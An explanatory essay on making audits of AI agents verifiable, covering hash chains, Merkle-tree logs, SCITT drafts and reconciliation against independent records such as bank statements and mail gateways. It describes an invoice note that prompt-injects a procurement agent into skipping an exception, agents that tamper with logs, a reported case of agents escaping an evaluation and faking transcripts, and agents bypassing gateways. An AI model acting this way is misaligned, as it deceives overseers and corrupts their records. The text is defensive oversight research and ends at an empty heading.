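# Audits of AI agents that an outsider can verify: guarding against dropped findings, edited reports and compromised logs

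## What an audit of an AI agent is, and three ways it can be falsified

An audit of an AI agent examines what the agent did over some period and compares it with a stated rule. It produces a report that other people rely on. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email, changing files or releasing payments, with limited human supervision. The harness is the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, and it usually writes the record of what happened.

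Audits of AI agents take their form from accountancy. *Three party relationship*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes a responsible party that does the work, a practitioner who examines it, and users who want to know whether it met the standard. For an AI agent, the responsible party is the operator, the company that runs the agent. The practitioner is the auditor, which can be a person, a firm or another AI system. The user is the reviewer, an outsider such as a customer, an insurer or a regulator who must decide whether to rely on the report.

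*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested giving external auditors privileged access to private information to test developers' claims, because companies have doubtful incentives when they report on themselves. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) added that auditing increases trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has consequences. Trust in the auditors is hard to secure. ICAEW's guide allows either the responsible party or the users to engage the practitioner, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports that the audited company pays in most third-party audits of algorithms today. A reviewer may therefore have reason to doubt both the operator, whose software wrote the records, and the auditor, whom the operator paid.

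### One invoice, from event to opinion

The example used here, a procurement agent, comes from Ghanem and Al-Bander. The agent reads purchase orders, goods receipts and invoices to compare what the company ordered, what arrived and what the supplier is charging for, a check called three-way matching. If they disagree, the agent should raise an exception so that a person looks at the invoice. The details that follow are invented.

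A company orders 120 chairs, but the warehouse receives 100. On 12 March the supplier sends an invoice for 120, with a note saying that the rest are on their way and no exception is needed. The model treats the note as an instruction (security researchers call this indirect prompt injection) and releases the full payment without raising an exception.

The harness carries out the payment call and writes an entry with the time, the tool, the invoice number, the amount and the result. In April the operator exports the March entries and gives them to the auditor, together with the orders, the receipts and the matching policy. The auditor repeats the match, sees that the company paid for 20 chairs it never received, and records the violation as a finding. Suppose there are seven findings for the month. The auditor drafts a report, the operator comments on the draft, and the auditor signs a final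 version. The reviewer sees only the signed version that the operator then posts on its website.

Even an honest auditor needs a detailed record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions the record must answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. One missing field can make a question unanswerable. If the harness logs that the agent released a payment but omits the amount, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the payment matched the goods, however many other events it contains.

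The claim under audit must also be stated carefully. "Our purchasing agent follows the rules" is too loose to test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks for four things before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Every payment the agent released in March met version 3 of the matching policy" could meet these requirements if the records, their writers and the verdict rule were also specified. The auditor can then find that the evidence supports the claim, that it contradicts the claim, or that the claim is undecidable. If the claim is undecidable, the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

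### Three ways to falsify the result

Somebody may drop a finding. The published report lists six violations, and the chairs are not among them. The loss can occur almost anywhere along the route:

- The agent can cause it by acting through some channel that the harness does not log. In the example it raised no exception, so anyone who merely counts exceptions will miss the payment.
- The operator can delete the entry before the export, or export the records of some departments and not others. It has an obvious motive, since its customers will read the report.
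- The auditor can leave the finding out to keep a paying client. An AI auditor can also miss it with no dishonest intent: Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a text which deceives the agent will tend to deceive an auditor built on the same family of models.
- Some designs place findings in a log that a separate organisation runs. This log operator can accept the entry and then fail to show it, because of a fault, or because someone paid or pressed it to.

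Dropping a finding is an awkward thing to detect because everything left in the report may be genuine.

Someone can also change the report after the auditor signs it. If the report lists seven findings, the operator, which controls the website, can change "seven" to "one" or cut the paragraph explaining that two departments were outside the audit. A digital signature exposes such edits to anyone who checks it. The auditor is harder to guard against because it holds the signing key. If the client complains, the auditor can sign a milder version with the original date, and both versions will pass the check. A log operator cannot forge the auditor's signature, but if two signed versions exist, it can show one to the regulator and the other to the customer, an attack known as a split view. The agent can take part only if its own credentials give it access to the system that publishes the report.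 An agent with broad access to a company's files might well have such credentials.

The remaining attack is on the system that stores the results. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agents' logs, considers an intruder who has taken over the machine the agent runs on. The intruder can edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different histories to different people. In the example, the March entry might now show a payment for 100 chairs, or there might be a new exception, dated 12 March, that nobody raised at the time. The operator's administrators can do all this with their ordinary rights, and they have most reason to do it once something has gone wrong and a lawyer has asked for the files. The company that hosts the machine also has access, though usually less motive. An agent can do it if it has permission to write to the machine that holds the log, and might do so because the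 log is in the way of finishing a task. The auditor can alter the database of findings, which it keeps, and a log operator can alter the log it runs.

### Four tools

Most of the defences in this field combine four cryptographic tools, none of them new.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data of any length. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different documents with the same SHA-256 hash. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012) describes hashes as a way to detect whether a message has changed since its hash was computed. A reviewer who noted the report's hash in April can compute it again in June and compare the two.

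Log designers also use hashes to link entries together. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, each row of the log contains the hash of the row before it, so changing one row breaks the chain from there on. But someone with permission to rewrite the whole table can recompute every hash, and an auditor can then detect the rewrite only by comparing the table's latest hash with a copy that someone else saved beforehand.

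A digital signature ties a document to the holder of a secret key. The auditor signs with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, says a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. If the auditor signs "seven violations" and the operator changes the text to "one violation", the check fails. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* explains that the recipient can also present the signature to a third party as evidence, and that the signer cannot easily disown it. A valid signature doesn't show that the report is true, because a false report of "no violations" would verify just as well if the auditor had signed it.

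A commitment fixes the content of a document before anyone reveals it. Suppose that on 3 April the auditor has seven findings but cannot yet publish them because they name suppliers. The auditor joins the list of findings to a long random number, computes the hash of the result and publishes only the hash. On 30 April the auditor releases the list and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash. If the auditor has removed a finding, the new hash will not match the published one. The random number prevents a supplier from working out the findings early by hashing a few likely versions of the list and seeing which one matches.

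A trusted timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain et al., 2001) sets out the usual procedure. The auditor sends the hash of the report to a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time from a reliable clock. The authority never sees the report, and the protocol forbids it to examine the hash beyond checking its length. If the seven-finding version is stamped 16:05 on 3 April, the operator cannot plausibly claim that someone made it up in May.

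A timestamp does not show that a document is the only version, so an auditor could have a harsh version and a mild one stamped on the same day and decide later which to show. A reviewer also has to trust the authority that issues the stamp. The protocol allows an organisation to have an authority for internal use, and a stamp from the operator's own authority would do little to reassure a reviewer who distrusts the operator.

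### Integrity and completeness

All four tools protect integrity, which means that entries have not changed since they were written. They don't ensure completeness, which means that everything that should have been recorded was. A log can have perfect integrity and still contain false entries or lack entries it should have. Financial auditors have long used a similar distinction. Zhao notes that the international auditing standard ISA 315 separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded).

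Zhao has a short proof that better cryptography will not close the gap, because the gap is a matter of logic. Suppose there are two versions of the procurement agent's March. In the first, the agent releases 2,000 payments, all of them proper, and the harness logs them all. In the second, the agent also releases an improper payment for the chairs, and the harness, which the operator controls, leaves it out of the log. The two logs and their hashes are identical, and the same signatures and timestamps fit both. Any method that reads only the log must therefore return the same verdict for both versions. "The evidence supports the claim" would be false for one of them, so the only sound verdict is that the claim is undecidable. The bank's record of payments, however, would differ between the two versions.

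The proof assumes that the audited company may omit actions but never invents them. Under this assumption, one authentic entry showing a payment that breached the policy is enough to contradict the claim about March, while supporting the claim requires evidence about payments that may be missing from the log. A reviewer can therefore rely more on a violation revealed by the operator's own records than on a clean result from the same records.

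Gaps can also arise without dishonesty. An export program that stops at a size limit may produce a file that ends on 19 March. The file will have a correct hash and a valid signature, but it is evidence about only nineteen days. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record include a declaration of scope: whether the observation ran to its end, what population it came from, and what its maker excluded and why. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a record of a decision must preserve, discusses Zhao's result and also recommends an explicit statement of what the record does not establish. A dishonest operator can still make a false declaration, but it must then put its name to a specific false statement, which is riskier than saying nothing.

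### What "trusting neither" leaves

A reviewer who trusts neither the operator nor the auditor still has to rely on some assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander say their protocol assumes that nobody has compromised the security hardware or the outside witness to the log, that the parties do not collude through channels the protocol leaves out, and that the parties' disclosures about their models are true. *Agent Flight Recorder* needs at least one of several conditions to hold, such as the survival on another machine of a copy of the log from before a break-in. Even then, the design protects only the earlier history and does not guarantee that new entries are true once an intruder fully controls the machine.

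A design can change whom an audit has to trust. It can rely on a party with less to gain from a false result, such as a bank, which has little interest in whether a customer followed its own matching policy. It can also rely on several parties who would all have to collude to falsify the result. Evaluating any scheme means identifying which trust assumption remains and who could break it.

There are five views on how to make an audit verifiable by outsiders. Supporters of sealed public logs would enter commitments to the records and findings in an append-only list, using Merkle trees (a way of combining many hashes into one). They depend on outsiders to watch the list and compare what they see. Others want a second writer, such as a bank or a mail gateway, to keep its own record of the agent's actions. This works only if the operator doesn't control that party. A third group would run the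 audit in a protected area of a processor that signs a statement of which code is running, known as attestation. They depend largely on the chip maker. Cryptographers offer zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, but somebody must still vouch for those inputs. A fifth group puts institutions first. They want auditors whom the operator neither chooses nor pays, with a legal right to see documents and penalties for anyone who lies to them. They depend on the authority that appoints the auditors.

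## The case for sealed public logs

The motive to falsify a record usually appears some time after the event, and supporters of sealed public logs want to use that delay. If the operator must publish a hash of every action soon after it happens, outsiders will already hold the original hashes by the time anyone wants to change the record. The operator can refuse to show the record behind a hash, but it cannot show an altered record without someone noticing. An auditor accepts the same restriction if it commits to each finding on the day it makes the finding.

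AI agents, as well as people, can tamper with records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) starts from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that the agents had tried to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents should not depend only on records that can change inside an environment the agents influence.

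*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven products that record what agents do and found none that lets a reader use cryptography to detect later changes to a stored trace.

### From timestamps to certificates

Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces the method to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who in 1991 proposed a timestamping service in which each stamp contains the hash of an earlier one, so that even the service would have trouble backdating a document. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey addressed logs kept on a machine that an intruder might later take over. In their design, the machine replaces its secret key after every entry and erases the old one, so an intruder who steals the current key cannot forge earlier entries. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how to arrange a log as a tree, which made the proofs much shorter.

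Certificate Transparency, which dates from 2013, uses such trees across the web. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority, but an authority that makes a mistake or is hacked may issue a certificate for a bank's website to a thief. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, which the bank can search for certificates it never requested. This helps the bank detect false certificates but doesn't stop anyone from issuing them. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, says that the system now protects billions of certificates and proposes the same structure for agents' actions.

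Part of the benefit does not carry over to agents. Anyone can read a certificate in a log, but a company would log only hashes of its purchase records, to keep them private, so the chair supplier could not recognise a false entry about itself. Outsiders can check that nobody has rewritten the log, but they can find a false entry only when somebody opens the records behind the hashes.

### Hash chains

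In a hash chain, such as the one in aiAuthZ, each hash after the first is computed from a log entry and the previous hash. If H is the hash function and e1, e2, e3 are the entries, then h1 = H(e1), h2 = H(e2, h1), h3 = H(e3, h2), and so on, so the newest hash depends on every entry in the log.

A plain hash chain can't protect its newest entry, because no later entry records that entry's hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports a test in which researchers edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, including the last two. A plain chain exposed the tampering at every position except the last. Keeping a copy of the newest hash on someone else's machine makes tampering there detectable too.

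Even a signed chain needs that outside copy, because an operator that holds the signing key can build a new chain and sign it too. Nian and colleagues rank digital signatures as the highest of four levels of record protection, above hash chains, append-only storage and no protection.

A hash chain protects only the data that goes into the hash, and designers can leave out data that matters. Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, proposes a portable archive of an agent's session, with a hash-chained log, an optional signature and a short script that verifies both. The hash of each row covers seven fields, including the tool's name, the time and the previous hash. Stone leaves out the inputs, the outputs and any error message so that people can shorten long outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. But in the chair example, the amount paid is an input. The operator could reduce it in April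 to the price of 100 chairs, and the script would still report that the session was intact and unmodified. Elsewhere in the draft, Stone writes that the chain reveals a change to any field, which is true only of those seven. Adding a hash of the inputs to each row would fix this and make each row 32 bytes longer.

The archive also contains its own public key and verification script, so someone who rewrites the log can replace both. Stone acknowledges that nothing in the archive shows whose key it is. A reviewer therefore needs to get the key and the script from somewhere else.

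Even honest parties can produce hashes that don't match. If two programs write the same payment with its fields in a different order, for example, the hashes will differ. Brömme therefore includes a separate step before hashing that puts each event in a fixed format, with rules for order, character encoding and timestamps.

### An eight-entry Merkle tree

Hash chains are slow to check. To show that an old entry belongs under the newest hash, the log operator must supply a hash for every later entry. For the oldest entry in a log of 80 million, that is about 2.6 gigabytes at 32 bytes per hash.

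A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For example, a log might have eight entries, with the chair payment sixth. The log operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results two at a time until one hash is left.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Top | r = H(p, q) |
| Halves | p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d) |
| Pairs | a = H(h1, h2), b = H(h3, h4), c = H(h5, h6), d = H(h7, h8) |
| Entries | h1 to h8, one hash for each entry |

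The log operator signs the top hash r together with the number of entries. A reviewer only has to keep this signed statement, called a checkpoint.

Suppose the operator now hands the reviewer the record of the chair payment and says that it is entry six. The log operator supplies three hashes as proof: h5, d and p. The reviewer hashes the record to get h6 and then works upwards:

1. H(h5, h6) gives c.
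2. H(c, d) gives q.
3. H(p, q) gives r.

If the result equals the r in the checkpoint, this inclusion proof shows that the record is in the log exactly as the reviewer received it. If the operator had changed the amount, h6 and every hash above it would be different. Nobody knows a practical way to find other values of h5, d and p that would still produce r. The reviewer learns nothing about the other seven entries except a few hashes.

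Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries (2³) needs three hashes. A log of 80 million entries falls between 2²⁶ (about 67 million) and 2²⁷ (about 134 million), so its proof needs at most 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. Crosby and Wallach, whom Zhang cites, put the proof for a log of that size at 3 kilobytes, which is larger than the hashes alone but still far smaller than 2.6 gigabytes. Zhang's system, PunkGo, produces proofs of 448 bytes, or exactly 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

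A reviewer also wants to know that the log has only grown. Suppose it had four entries on 11 March and eight on 13 March, and the reviewer has a checkpoint from each day. The 11 March checkpoint contains p, the top hash of the four-entry tree, which is also the hash of the left half of the eight-entry tree. To prove that the first four entries are unchanged, the log operator sends only q, the hash of the right half. The reviewer computes H(p, q) and checks that it equals r, the top hash in the 13 March checkpoint. If someone had altered entry two between those dates, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and nobody could find a q that made H(p, q) equal r.

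This consistency proof is short because the earlier checkpoint covered four entries, and four is a power of two. If it had covered only three, its top hash would have been H(a, h3), and the proof would need four hashes: a, h3, h4 and q. The reviewer would first combine a and h3 to confirm the old top hash, then compute b = H(h3, h4), p = H(a, b) and r = H(p, q) to get the new one. In general, the number of hashes in a proof grows only with the number of levels in the tree.

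All this assumes that the reviewer holds the same checkpoints as everyone else. Designers of public logs add outside witnesses to guard against split views, in which a log's operator shows different versions of the log to different people.

### The roles in a standard log

Certificate Transparency handles one kind of document, but *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a log for any kind of signed statement. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard. Engineers usually call the architecture SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Its worked examples come from the software industry, but an audit report fits the format without changes.

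The party that makes a statement, called the issuer, signs it and names the thing it is about. In the chair example, the auditor issues the report. The auditor sends the signed report, or only its hash if the content is sensitive, to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service authenticates the sender, checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. The auditor attaches the receipt to the report, and the reviewer, whom Birkholz and colleagues call a relying party, can check both without contacting the service. Their sample receipt is for the last entry in a log of eight and contains three hashes, as in the tree above.

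The service must register its own admission rules in the log, so it cannot quietly change them and deny it later. An issuer can register the same statement with several services and collect a receipt from each. Anyone with access to the log can list everything an issuer has registered, so if the auditor registers a harsh report on 3 April and a mild one on 30 April, the reviewer can find both.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registration proves who issued a statement, but the statement may still be false. Issuers can also refuse to register statements, or register only some of them. The paper advises relying parties to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. If customers and regulators followed this advice, an operator could not expect anyone to rely on an unregistered report. It could still hide an unwelcome report by neither registering nor publishing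 it.

### Drafts that adapt the log to agents

Several people have written Internet-Drafts that apply this architecture to agents. An Internet-Draft is an IETF working document that an individual can submit, and it lapses after six months unless its author renews it. None of these drafts has the standing of RFC 9943.

The most detailed proposal is *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026). The operator issues the records, and an "evidence custodian" with no financial or operational interest in the agent runs the log. Every material action, such as a payment, a contract or access to regulated data, must produce exactly one record. The record contains hashes of the agent's input and of the outcome, which AIVS leaves unprotected. Each new link in the chain is a single hash of the record's content, the previous link, the time and the agent's identifier. Records are also numbered consecutively,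 and the custodian must check that the chain is unbroken before admitting the next one. If the operator deletes record 57 after making record 58, the custodian will refuse record 58. But the operator's own software assigns the numbers, so a payment that never received one leaves no gap. Emirdag says the evidence shows what the operator recorded and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the action was correct or legal.

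*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) includes a use case in which a procurement agent runs for weeks while its permissions change. Users, agents and outside services each write their own records and pass along a shared identifier that links them. A separate store keeps the records, because an agent's own recording can't alone give a third party evidence that nobody can later disown. In this design, the log is meant to show only that a record existed, with a certain content, when it was registered.

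The first version of Emirdag's draft, from April 2026, was valid until 15 October 2026. Kuehlewind and Birkholz renewed theirs in September 2026, and it runs until 11 March 2027. Stone's runs until 8 March 2027. Toraman's draft, *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), runs until 16 February 2027. Supporters have also asked for an IETF meeting session, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, with 45 minutes to discuss a proposed charter.

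Some of the authors have an interest in the result. Stone works at SwarmSync.AI, which distributes the reference verifier for AIVS, and the draft's listed uses include score badges for websites and attachments to unsolicited sales messages. Emirdag works at VERIDIC Inc., and the draft calls for an independent custodian working under service agreements, a role someone would presumably be paid to fill. Zhang and Seyedkazemi Ardebili each describe a system they built. These interests are a reason to want tests by other people, though they don't make the cryptography wrong.

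### What sealing costs

Published measurements suggest that sealing a record takes little time compared with running a model. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. Every hundredth event took far longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder then built a Merkle tree and signed its top hash for publication. Zhang reports that PunkGo took a median of under 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions per second.

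Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, takes a median of 8.3 milliseconds. That covers much more than writing a log entry. Before a tool runs, Aegis extracts the text of the call, sends it to a separate service, scans it for signs of attack and decides whether to allow it, block it or ask a person. It then writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. A language model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, by their estimate, so the whole check would be hard to notice.

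These numbers come from small tests. The main tests in *Agent Flight Recorder* used artificial workloads, and the check against real agents covered only 38 events. In a larger test, Seyedkazemi Ardebili sent records to NovaFabric from 314 machines in ten regions. The system lost none of them, but it handled no more than about 62 requests a second, and the slowest 1% of requests took over 26 seconds.

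Publication takes money as well as time. *Agent Flight Recorder* groups events into batches of 100 and puts one 32-byte hash per batch on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Each published hash covers the new batch and the previous published hash, so a missing batch leaves a visible break. Recording 100,000 events this way would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the fees, so the dollar amounts are rough. At one event per second, an intruder could still rewrite up to 100 seconds of history with batches of 100. Batches of ten cut this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

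The argument for a blockchain is that the parties need not agree beforehand on whose log to trust. *Agent Flight Recorder* concedes that an ordinary transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when they can agree. An operator and its auditor can easily agree when they sign their contract, but the reviewer, who may be a customer arriving a year later, had no say in the choice. A regulator or industry body that published a list of acceptable logs would solve most of that problem without a blockchain.

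Designers also have to decide what happens when the recorder fails. Seyedkazemi Ardebili requires that recording never delay the agent, so NovaFabric drops or summarises events when its storage is full. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the agent keeps running when the blockchain is unavailable, so the unprotected part of its history grows. A stricter operator could stop the agent until the recorder works again. This seems better for payments, because a late payment usually does less harm than one that nobody can audit. However, a company whose agents answer customers around the clock may not accept it.

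### What the designers do not promise

A log preserves false entries just as it preserves true ones. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. Stone makes the same point about an agent that controls its own logging. Brömme adds that a compromised system could suppress what really happened and publish the hash of a harmless substitute. Brömme's paper describes an architecture and reports no tests of performance or security.

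This is a practical worry with current agent software. Nian and colleagues cite an automated code scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The scan did not measure log quality, but they argue, reasonably, that software with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, and sealing those records would not improve them.

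PunkGo also has no defence against someone with full administrative rights over the machine. In an audit, the operator has those rights and can stop the program, change the stored entries and rebuild the whole tree. Zhang designed PunkGo for people who run agents on their own computers, and it does stop an agent from altering the log through the system's own interface. It can export its top hashes, but outsiders do not yet have a way to compare them, so for now it guards against tampering by agents better than against tampering by the operator.

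Hashes also cannot restore a lost record. If the operator deletes the file on the chair payment and nobody has a copy, the reviewer can tell from the log that a file existed on 12 March but not what it contained. An operator might prefer deleting the file to handing it over. The reviewer at least knows that the record is missing and can refuse to accept any claim about March that depends on it.

Events that never reach the log are a separate problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric captured on average about 65% of the kinds of evidence it was supposed to, although it recorded every expected model call and every expected call through its main tool interface.

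A sealed log still lets a reviewer verify one thing, that the operator has not changed entries since committing them. Suppose the harness logged the chair payment on 12 March and the reviewer has kept the checkpoint from 13 March. In June the operator produces the payment record. If the record passes the inclusion proof against that checkpoint, it is exactly the one the operator committed in March. If a consistency proof also links the March checkpoint to the current one, every other entry the March checkpoint covers is still in place and unchanged. The operator cannot have changed 120 chairs to 100, and an exception it invents in April can only appear after the March entries, whatever date it carries.

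## The case for a record the agent's software does not write

If the harness had left the chair payment out of its log on 12 March, every inclusion and consistency proof would still have passed, because those proofs cover only the entries that somebody submitted. Supporters of a second writer argue that a seal can show that a record is unchanged, but not that it was true and complete. To check that, they say, a reviewer needs another account of the same events, kept by a party that the harness does not control.

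Operating systems already keep audit trails that the audited program cannot change. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, contrast this with AI agents, which write their own logs to files that their tools can modify. Some tests of agents also collect evidence independently of the agent. The benchmark *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) scores agents from logs and before-and-after snapshots recorded by the test framework, rather than from what the agents report about themselves.

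In the chair example, the natural second writer is the company's bank. The auditor gets the March statement directly from the bank, so the operator can't edit it, and compares it with the harness's log. If a payment appears only in the statement, the log is incomplete. If it appears only in the log, either the entry is false or the payment failed. Bookkeepers call this reconciliation and do it every month.

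### What it takes to support a claim

Zhao states the argument most precisely. One authentic violation contradicts a claim of full compliance, but to support the claim, an auditor needs proof that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions must comply.

In Zhao's model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

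Zhao's lemma states that if two possible histories leave identical records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both. The two versions of the procurement agent's March were such a pair. When the audited party wrote all the records, any history in which the claim is true has a counterpart in which it is false, because the party could have taken an improper action and left it out. A sound rule can therefore never return "supported" from the audited party's records alone.

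A checkpoint held by an honest outsider does not change the result if it covers only entries that the audited party submitted. Zhao states this as a separate corollary. It applies even to the best possible transparency log, so an operator could run one without fault and still have no evidence that its agent always complied.

This proof fails if there is a second writer, meaning that something other than the agent's software writes one of the records. If every improper payment would appear on a bank statement, adding one to the history would change the records. Zhao presents a second writer only as a necessary condition. For the records to support a claim, it must also be impossible for any action to bypass the second writer, which is much harder to establish.

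The same reasoning covers approvals. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each payment, and only the agent's own log shows that anyone did. A twin history in which nobody approved anything has the same log, so again the log can't support the claim that a person approved each payment. This problem is common because agents often record the approvals of their own actions.

### The March emails

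Zhao applies the method to an invented case, without running an agent. A firm's agent summarises a folder of legal documents and emails them out, and the firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao turns this into a claim that an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a permission, called a grant, that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The firm's authorisation server issues the grant, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out.

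The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve a batch of documents at once. But three records from different systems support it: the agent's log, the server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The gateway computes the hash of every attachment itself.

Suppose the auditor starts with only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent is allowed to email any address, although its task involves a single outside lawyer. That is worth reporting, but the auditor still can't tell whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration contains no emails.

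For one email on 4 March, all three logs are available and agree. The server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent recorded sending the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway recorded the delivery a second later with the same recipient and hash, so this email complied. The auditor would have to match all the other deliveries in the same way to support the claim about the whole month.

On 6 March the agent emails an attachment to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the gateway recorded the delivery, but the server has no grant for it. The claim for March covers every email, so this one disproves it, whatever the evidence about the others. The auditor can reach that verdict even if some of the other records are missing.

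The violation is the absence of a grant, so to confirm it the auditor must know that the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued one. The chair payment is simpler to check, because an invoice for 120 chairs and a receipt for 100 show the violation directly.

The chat confirmation does not help the firm, because the agent's own interface wrote it and it shows only that something happened in a chat window under a user's account. Zhao cites a draft identity standard for agents under which such a confirmation does not count as authorisation by itself.

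A third email has no grant in the agent's log, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving it to new storage. Zhao's verdict for this email is "undecidable", and the lost log is a separate finding about record-keeping. The verdict is logically right, but it gives an operator a reason to lose logs. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing but does not answer. A customer could settle this by contract, for example by treating an unexplained gap as a breach.

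Suppose the agent's log is signed, its hash chain verifies, and it lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway's record lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have been using the account. Without a record of which program sent the fourth email, the auditor cannot say whether the agent was responsible. An operator could avoid this doubt by giving the agent an account that no person uses.

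Zhao's independent writers are other teams at the same company. The identity team exports the server's log, and the IT department exports the gateway's. They check the agent and the team that runs it, but a chief executive could probably make all three logs agree. An outside reviewer who distrusts the whole company therefore needs at least one record from outside it.

### What sequence numbers catch

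Some drafts for agent logs are meant to reveal omissions without a second writer. Emirdag numbers records consecutively for this purpose, which exposes a deleted or reordered record but not an action that never received a number.

The numbers also may not reveal that records are missing from the end of a series. If an operator submits records 0 to 56 and then stops, nothing in the chain suggests that there was a record 57. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, another Internet-Draft, therefore recommends ending each session with a record that states how many records the session contains. If a crash prevents the software from writing a record, the software must add a recovery record to document the gap. For high-risk systems, Sharif also requires a record before any payment and expects another after it, so if nobody logs the outcome, the first record is left unmatched. These measures help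 only once an action has entered the log. IETF's *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (2026), which links each attempt to an outcome, states that its mechanism alone cannot detect a system that bypasses logging entirely.

The more important detail in these drafts is where the recording takes place. Emirdag leaves this open, so a wrapper inside the harness and a proxy outside it would both conform, although the proxy's record is much better evidence. Under IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, and the agent never holds the key. Sharif lets an agent record its own actions if no outside authority has vouched for its identity. For other agents, the draft recommends that a gateway, a separate process or an external monitor write the records and sign them with its own key. Sharif argues that an independent component has no incentive to omit anything. This is true if an outsider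 runs the component, but an operator that runs its own gateway has as much reason to falsify that log as any other log.

Dogru (2026), in *Disclosure Evidence*, works out reconciliation for agents that read databases. A gateway between the agent and the database issues a signed receipt for each access, and the database keeps its own counters of the queries it has run. The reconciler takes a snapshot of the counters at the start and end of a period. It then looks for a receipt naming each table (or other data object) whose queries increased, and gives each item one of five results:

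- The two accounts match.
- The database recorded activity for which there is no receipt. The agent may have gone around the gateway, or the receipts may have been lost.
- There is a receipt, but the database recorded no activity.
- A rule that the operator stated beforehand excludes the item.
- The evidence does not settle the matter.

If any counter is lower at the end of a period than at the start, someone has reset it, and the reconciler must reject the whole period. An attacker who resets the counters therefore gets an error instead of a clean report.

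Dogru acknowledges that the two records can easily disagree even when nobody has falsified either one. The gateway and the database have separate clocks, and in one case a three-second difference put a receipt outside the period and made a proper access look like a bypass. One agent request can also produce several database queries, so the reconciler cannot compare totals and checks only that some receipt names each table. An agent could therefore read the customer table once through the gateway and a thousand more times around it without the reconciler detecting a problem. The operator also declares how requests correspond to queries and how far the clocks may differ, so the result can be no more reliable than those declarations.

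### Sixteen frameworks and 28 false records

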